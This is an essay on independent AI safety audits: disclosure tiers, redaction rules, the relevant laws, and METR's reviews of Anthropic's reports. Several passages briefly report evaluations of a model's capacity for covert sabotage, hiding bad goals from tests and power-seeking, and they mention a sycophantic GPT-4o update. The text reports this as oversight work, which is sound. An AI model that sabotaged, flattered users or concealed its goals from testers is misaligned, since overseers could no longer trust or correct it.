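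A delay is easier to justify than a permanent veto. In September OpenAI published principles for outside assessors that include time to fix findings before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). That is reasonable for a weakness that attackers could still use, but the company can take as long as it likes unless the contract sets a deadline. Security researchers commonly give software companies 90 days to fix a flaw, then publish it even if it hasn't been fixed. An AI auditor could do the same and withhold only the details that would still be dangerous. Repeated extensions, or a report that appears only after the company has released the model, suggest that the delay protects the company more than its users.

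### Standards for the auditors themselves

Transluce will document its working conditions at OpenAI using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. It sets minimum conditions for access, independence and transparency in outside evaluations. A common standard makes it easier to compare agreements that companies negotiate separately, and harder for a company to persuade each evaluator that the others have accepted worse terms. But an evaluator can document its conditions under AEF-1 without meeting the standard. Evaluators also wrote the standard, so someone else should check whether they follow it.

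Koivula and Tlaie want recognised bodies to accredit assessors against agreed standards for methods, transparency and impartiality. They also want the fund to require assessors to have experience and strong internal security. In American financial auditing, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, funded by levies on listed companies and brokers, inspects auditors' work and can discipline them. An AI equivalent could examine a sample of each auditor's evaluations, including records that the auditor could not publish. If it accredited organisations too early, though, it might lock in weak methods and exclude small teams with better ones. It could start by accrediting auditors for narrow tasks with settled methods, such as rerunning a fixed prompt set.

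Koivula and Tlaie would also replace an assessor after a set period, so that it doesn't become too dependent on one company. Rotation is difficult in a field with only a few dozen organisations, because each new team has to learn the company's systems. American rules for financial audits offer a compromise, under which the lead partner must change every five years but the firm can stay.

Individuals have conflicts of interest too. An evaluator who used to work for an AI company may still own its shares, and one who hopes to work there may avoid offending it. OpenAI's protocols have headings for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Conflicts can also involve a whole organisation, since an assessor that hopes to be bought by an AI company has a strong reason to please it. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion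 and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is a good sign, but an assessor should disclose any such offer.

### What the law requires

Laws on AI safety more often require companies to disclose their own work than to let an outsider check it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing that risk. A company could comply by truthfully reporting that the evaluators' role was small. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly audits by an independent third party from 2026, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

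The EU's Code of Practice goes further by committing companies that sign its safety chapter to having qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks, in addition to the companies' own tests. The two main exceptions are for a model that is similarly safe to one already assessed and for a company that has searched properly and failed to find a qualified evaluator. The company still chooses the evaluator, and the commitment covers tests of the model rather than an audit of the whole organisation. The AI Act's own duties apply whether or not a company signs.

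The White House accord leaves so much open that a company could hire a close commercial partner, give it a narrow task, and still say it had kept its promise.

Insurers could press companies to undergo audits without a new audit law. Koivula and Tlaie suggest lower premiums for companies that undergo credible assessments, as part of a system that also makes developers clearly liable for the harm their AI causes. An insurer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to reject a lenient auditor. But it would first need to estimate how likely an accident is and how much it would cost, and nobody has the claims history to calculate either for the worst AI risks.

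## Deciding what to report to the public, to auditors and to regulators

An auditor with good access and the right to publish still has to decide how much each reader should see. A hospital choosing a chatbot needs to know its failure rate, and a regulator may need the transcript in which the chatbot explained something dangerous. An attacker would want both, so a single report for everyone would either help attackers or leave the regulator without enough evidence.

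*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), recommends that evaluators be as open as possible by default. ISED wants them to publish at least the test's purpose and method, the model and its settings, the uncertainty in the result, and any conflicts of interest. They may hold back attack techniques, datasets with dangerous contents, and test questions that a model could train on. How much they hold back should depend on the audience. The public gets enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as governments can get more, and the developer may need every detail of a weakness to fix it.

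A workable scheme needs to set deadlines and specify who resolves disagreements between a company and an evaluator about an omission, but ISED does neither.

### Four audiences and one rule

| Audience | Content | Level of detail | Delay | Who may challenge an omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public | The claim, the verdict, failure rates, the protocol, the public prompts, who paid, and a list of what is missing | Totals with margins of error; no breakdown that would guide an attacker | None for routine results; for a live weakness, a week after the fix or 90 days after discovery, whichever comes first | Anyone can ask the auditor, who answers publicly |
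| Vetted researchers and customers | Results by topic, language and product setting; a sample of graded answers; warnings that affect customers' own products | Enough to regrade answers or adjust safeguards; no working attacks | Days for warnings, about a month after the fix for research data | The recipients, who may publish the fact that the company refused them |
| The independent auditor | All test runs, prompts, transcripts and relevant logs, and the company's internal report | Everything within the scope of the audit | None | The auditor, in public, without revealing the content |
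| The regulator | The auditor's full report, notices of serious findings, and everything on the list of withheld items that it asks for | A summary at first, then any record on request | 72 hours for a serious finding | The regulator, which can demand the item; the auditor can alert it |

The 72-hour period matches a deadline in New York's new AI law, and the 90-day period is common in software security. Nobody has tried either in an AI audit of this kind, so both may need changing.

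More audiences also mean more opportunities to leave something out, so the scheme needs one rule for all four audiences. The company must list every item it withholds, by category, with a reason. The auditor, who has seen the items, may say publicly whether the company was right to withhold them and whether they change the conclusion.

An entry in the list could read: "Attack methods, one passage. The weakness can still be exploited. Readers who saw the passage would have less confidence in the biology result." An attacker can do very little with this entry, but a customer learns from it that the published result looks better than the evidence behind it. "Confidential information" is too broad to be a category, because it could cover a trade secret, a dangerous recipe or an embarrassing number.

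The auditor should state in every report whether any redacted information was important to its conclusions, even if none was. Otherwise, when a report lacks this statement, readers won't know whether nothing important was redacted or the company objected to the statement. In its study of risks inside four AI companies, METR stated in one sentence that no redacted information from any of the four had been important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

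The list of redactions can't always be complete. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed. The auditor can count such a redaction in the total, say whether it affects the conclusion, and give the full entry only to the regulator.

### One finding, from the first day to the yearly report

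Suppose an auditor tests a chatbot every month on 1,000 held-back biology prompts (all figures are invented). The chatbot usually fails on 5 of them, or 0.5%. The company updates the model one Monday, and in a test that night the chatbot fails on 40, or 4%. The 95% confidence interval for the new rate runs from about 2.9% to 5.4%, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the increase. A change of grader might explain it, so the auditor should have people read all 40 answers, which takes a few hours, before raising the alarm.

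On day 1, the company hears first and gets the most detail. Its engineers need examples to find the fault, so the auditor gives them some of the failing prompts and retires those prompts from the test. The regulator gets a short notice with the two rates, the model versions, the number of people using the new version and what the company is doing about the fault. The notice leaves out the dangerous answers, which the regulator doesn't need yet. Customers who build products on the model get a confidential warning to stay on the previous version. The warning doesn't mention biology, because a message to thousands of customers will probably leak.

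The company tells the public and outside researchers nothing on day 1 if the weak version is still running. If each new prompt had an independent chance of success, someone trying to get a harmful answer would need about 25 attempts on average, compared with 200 before the update. After an announcement, more people might try while harmful answers were easier to get. But if the company can restore the old version within hours, it should do so and announce the problem the same day, since people could no longer exploit the weakness.

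The auditor can prove later what it knew and when. On day 1 it publishes a hash of its dated notice combined with a long random number, and after the fix it publishes the notice and the number. It has to publish a hash after every monthly test, because if it did so only after finding a problem, the public could infer from the hash that there was one.

On day 12 the company says it has repaired the model. The auditor repeats the test with 1,000 prompts from its reserve, in case the company has fixed only the examples it saw. The model fails on 6, or 0.6%, with a confidence interval of about 0.2% to 1.3%. This rules out a rate of 4%, but doesn't prove that the rate is back to exactly 0.5%. The auditor also checks that the model still answers harmless biology questions, such as those from students, because a rushed fix may have made it refuse them.

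Within a week, a public notice reports the product's name, the dates, the three rates with their margins of error, and whether a search of the logs found any real misuse. The notice should make clear that 4% is the failure rate in the test, not in everyday use. It lists the failing prompts as withheld. The auditor can instead describe how it made and validated the prompts and add a few synthetic examples, as ISED suggests for dangerous datasets.

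About a month after the fix, vetted researchers get the results broken down by broad topic, along with the number of distinct ideas behind the prompts. A few biosecurity specialists can read a sample of the answers on the company's premises. The regulator learns what caused the failure, what the log search covered and why the company's own tests didn't catch the problem before the update. If the company hasn't fixed the weakness after 90 days, the auditor publishes the rates and says that the problem remains, without describing how to exploit it.

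The yearly report should list every monthly result separately. If a model failed on 4% of the prompts in one month and 0.5% in each of the other 11, the average for the year would be about 0.8%, which would hide the bad month. The report also gives the number of serious findings, the longest time to a fix, and the withheld items that the company has since released. The prompts that the model failed on may have to stay secret for longer if they also cause failures in other companies' models.

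A gap in Anthropic's safeguards shows why a notice after the fix is useful. The company's Risk Report of 14 August 2026, which covers the period to 15 July, disclosed that contractors had exchanged 133 million messages with its models while the bioweapon filters were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The gap lasted eleven months. This case differs from one in which the public gets a worse model, because it involved filters and contractors. But a periodic report suits the full account of such a failure better than the first notice, because the report's date depends on the calendar rather than on when the company closed the gap.

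### Anthropic's tiers for evaluators

In October 2026 Anthropic set out three tiers of its own, which sort evaluators by what they may see and publish, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | More information | Without approval; Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can challenge the redactions publicly |
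| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Much the same as tier 2 |

Six METR employees have the highest level of access, which includes company hardware, office space and internal systems. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and safety practices. It can remove customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR may publicly question a redaction if it doesn't reveal the redacted content. These terms come close to the rule above and are better than those METR and Redwood Research accepted for their review of OpenAI's monitors in the summer. The two nonprofits told CNA that they expected more transparency in future.

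SecureBio, which is in Anthropic's lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic has good reason to check the text first, because a careless sentence could do the most harm in biology. But few readers can judge the subject for themselves, so most depend on SecureBio's verdict. Anthropic could let SecureBio publish a verdict without approval and still keep control over dangerous details. The company has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review.

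The tier describes the evaluator's access, but readers can easily mistake it for a grade of the assessment. An evaluator with employee-like access may have examined only one narrow question, and important findings can come from evaluators with little access. Anyone citing an assessment should state both the evaluator's access and its publication rights.

### How METR judges a redaction

METR has a method for deciding whether a company was right to remove something. It first used the method in its 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk, and it applies four criteria:

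- scope: what the company removed, and how much;
- justification: whether the company's stated reason is the real one;
- balance: whether the company's interest in secrecy outweighs the public's interest in knowing;
- materiality: whether the missing text bears on any of METR's disagreements with the company.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, published in March 2026, assesses the five redactions in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed four to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR agreed with most of the labels but found that one of the four passages labelled as intellectual property contained none, although it was commercially sensitive. It also thought the public safety label should have mentioned operational security. METR judged that publishing any of the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without adding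 much to the public's understanding of the risk, but that the company could have released part of one passage with little downside. The redacted material did not greatly affect METR's conclusions.

These are small corrections, and a company that expects someone to check its labels will probably choose them more carefully. But the criteria don't cover all the information that readers don't see. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions from METR in private, and METR did not assess whether the company should have included the answers in its report.

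In its private answers to METR, Anthropic said that its scan for training environments that rewarded power-seeking had failed to run on 4% of them. It also said that some experiments on covert sabotage had methodological problems, so Opus 4.6 was probably less capable of it than the published score suggested. This made METR slightly less worried about the score but slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected errors. Other private answers led METR to soften or drop an objection.

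Readers know about the scan and the experiments because METR included them in its review. Anthropic's report showed no redactions for this information because it had never contained it. A list of withheld items should therefore include the passages the company deleted and any relevant facts it gave the auditor privately.

### What the law sends to regulators and to the public

Three sets of rules divide safety information between regulators and the public: the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027.

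| Rules | The regulator receives | The public receives |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The company's safety framework and a report on each model, without redactions unless national security law requires them; first reports of serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risks |
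| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger; regular summaries of the risks from models used internally | The safety framework, a report with each new model, and from 2027 a yearly anonymised summary of incidents from the state |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents within 72 hours of the company determining that one occurred | The company's safety framework, and yearly reports from a new state office |

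SB 53 lets a company redact its public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The company must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as it can without defeating the redaction's purpose, and keep the original for five years. But the law doesn't assign an independent auditor to read the original and tell the public whether the reason is justified. The EU's AI Office receives the originals from companies that sign the Code, but confidentiality duties limit what it can pass on.

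None of these laws would clearly have brought the rise from 0.5% to 4% to the public's attention. California's definition of a critical safety incident covers physical injuries after someone steals a model or its developer loses control of it, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer outside a test. A bad test result that hurt nobody probably doesn't qualify. The EU's duty to report serious incidents also concerns harm that has already happened. However, a company that signed the Code must update its model report and send the update to the AI Office if it has reason to think its case for accepting the risk no longer holds. The European regulator might therefore learn of the rise even if California's did not.

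For now, the contract between the company and the auditor would have to require the notice to the regulator on day 1. The contract should specify the trigger in advance, for example a failure rate on held-back biology prompts that is at least twice the previous one and above 1%. Without a number, people who would rather not report a result will decide whether it is serious enough to report.

### Two versions of an audit

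Technology companies have long reported the results of their security audits in two versions, under a system run by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. METR's SOC 2 report is part of this system. A SOC 2 report goes to a restricted group, usually customers who have signed a confidentiality agreement. It describes the company's systems, and the Type 2 version also lists each test of the controls and its result. A SOC 3 report covers the same kind of controls and includes the auditor's opinion, but it leaves out the detailed tests so that anyone may read it.

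The arrangement works because the same auditor is responsible for both versions, and the company can't turn a bad opinion into a good one for the public. Its weakness is that an overall opinion doesn't show individual failures. Suppose an auditor tests 60 controls and 3 fail, but not badly enough to change the opinion. Customers with the SOC 2 report can see which three failed and decide whether they matter, while readers of the SOC 3 report see only that the controls were effective. A public AI audit should at least state how many tests the company failed.

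The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board uses secrecy as an incentive when it inspects financial auditors. Part I of its inspection reports is public and describes faults in particular audits without naming the clients. Part II contains criticisms of the firm's quality control. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act keeps those criticisms private if the firm fixes the problems to the Board's satisfaction within 12 months. If it doesn't, the Board publishes them.

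An AI auditor could use the same incentive for faults in a company's safety procedures, such as a monitor whose output nobody checks. The firm gets a chance to repair the fault in private, and the Board decides whether it has done so. But 12 months is too long for a fault in a model that the company may replace twice in that time. The process can also take much longer. The Board issued its report on the 2007 inspection of Deloitte in May 2008 but did not publish the private part until October 2011. An AI scheme should set a date for automatic publication, unless the regulator gives a public reason for an extension.

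### How much to publish

The best argument for publishing more is that outsiders find mistakes that insiders and a single auditor miss. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, from May 2025, gives the example of an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. OpenAI's tests missed the problem, which outside experts might have caught if they had known what the tests covered. Google also released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published information about its safety testing, so until then outsiders couldn't tell whether it had done any. People who have to prepare for a danger also need information, and Transformer argues that biosecurity experts and officials should be told at once if a model can explain new routes to a biological weapon.

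A company can safely publish a lot even about biology results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Under this standard, model reports would explain what the tests measure, how the company ran them and how the results affected its decisions. People from METR and SecureBio, who have practical experience of what is dangerous to disclose, helped write the paper.

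Publishing some information increases the danger, and once public it cannot be withdrawn. ISED warns evaluators to consider what a reader could infer from a report as well as what it states. Two tables that are harmless separately can reveal a weak point when someone compares them. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's co-founder and responsible scaling officer, made a related argument about METR's November assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. He acknowledged that heavy redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But he said that explaining what drove the speedup would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

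Publication can also discourage testing, because a company that has to announce every bad result has a reason to run fewer or easier tests. Private reporting lets its staff look for problems without fear of bad publicity. This is probably the best reason to give a company time before a finding becomes public, but it is a weak reason to keep the finding secret permanently, particularly when an outsider chooses and runs the tests.

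McCandlish's argument doesn't extend to most of the figures in a safety audit, though it may well be right about training methods. A competitor can't build a better model by knowing that a chatbot fails on 0.5% of biology prompts, and an attacker gains little once the company has fixed the fault. The audit's totals, methods and verdicts should be published by default, and the company should have to justify each item it wants to keep secret. Public-safety and commercial reasons for secrecy often apply to the same passage, and outsiders can't tell which one persuaded the company, so the auditor's opinion on each redaction is useful.

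### When redactions and summaries mislead

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages on the speedup. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, including an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR disclosed this at the top of the public version and gave Anthropic's reason for the redactions, which was to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

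The disclosure worked as it should, but the result was still unsatisfactory because readers can't weigh the evidence. They know only that it exists, roughly what kind it is and that METR relied on it. METR told them that they had to rely on its judgement more than it considered ideal. That reliance matters here because, by METR's own account, much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

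One remedy is to show the full report to a second reviewer, from a different organisation, who publishes only whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Another is to set a date for reviewing each redaction, since a training method that would help competitors in November 2026 may be common knowledge a year later. An auditor could also track the proportion of important evidence that a company redacts in each report. A rising proportion would be a sign of overuse, even if each redaction had a reason.

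A public summary can mislead even when nothing in it is redacted. Anthropic's public report in August said that AI had sped up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

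The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate but left out the uncertainty, and a reader would probably have imagined a figure well below 2. ETV Bharat reports that METR, after reading both versions and other non-public data, concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". This could have happened without any intent to deceive, because people who shorten a document tend to keep the estimate and drop the uncertainty.

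Summaries of an auditor's own work have the same problem. In its review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. A company could accurately quote that agreement alone, but readers would then think the company's tests had established much more than they had. METR also found significant problems with the analysis behind the conclusion, and was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model could not hide bad goals from the company's tests. The main evidence for a limit on the model's ability to act alone was a small survey of Anthropic's employees. METR said its confidence came partly from the public having already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

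The auditor can prevent some overstatement by writing the sentence that the company may quote and including the main reservation in it. It can also compare the public and private versions claim by claim and list those that sound more certain in public. Companies sometimes correct their reports after a review, so the auditor should keep a record of the changes. When Anthropic planned to revise the section on automated research in its February 2026 report, METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. METR also promised to publish another update if Anthropic's final text changed METR's opinion.
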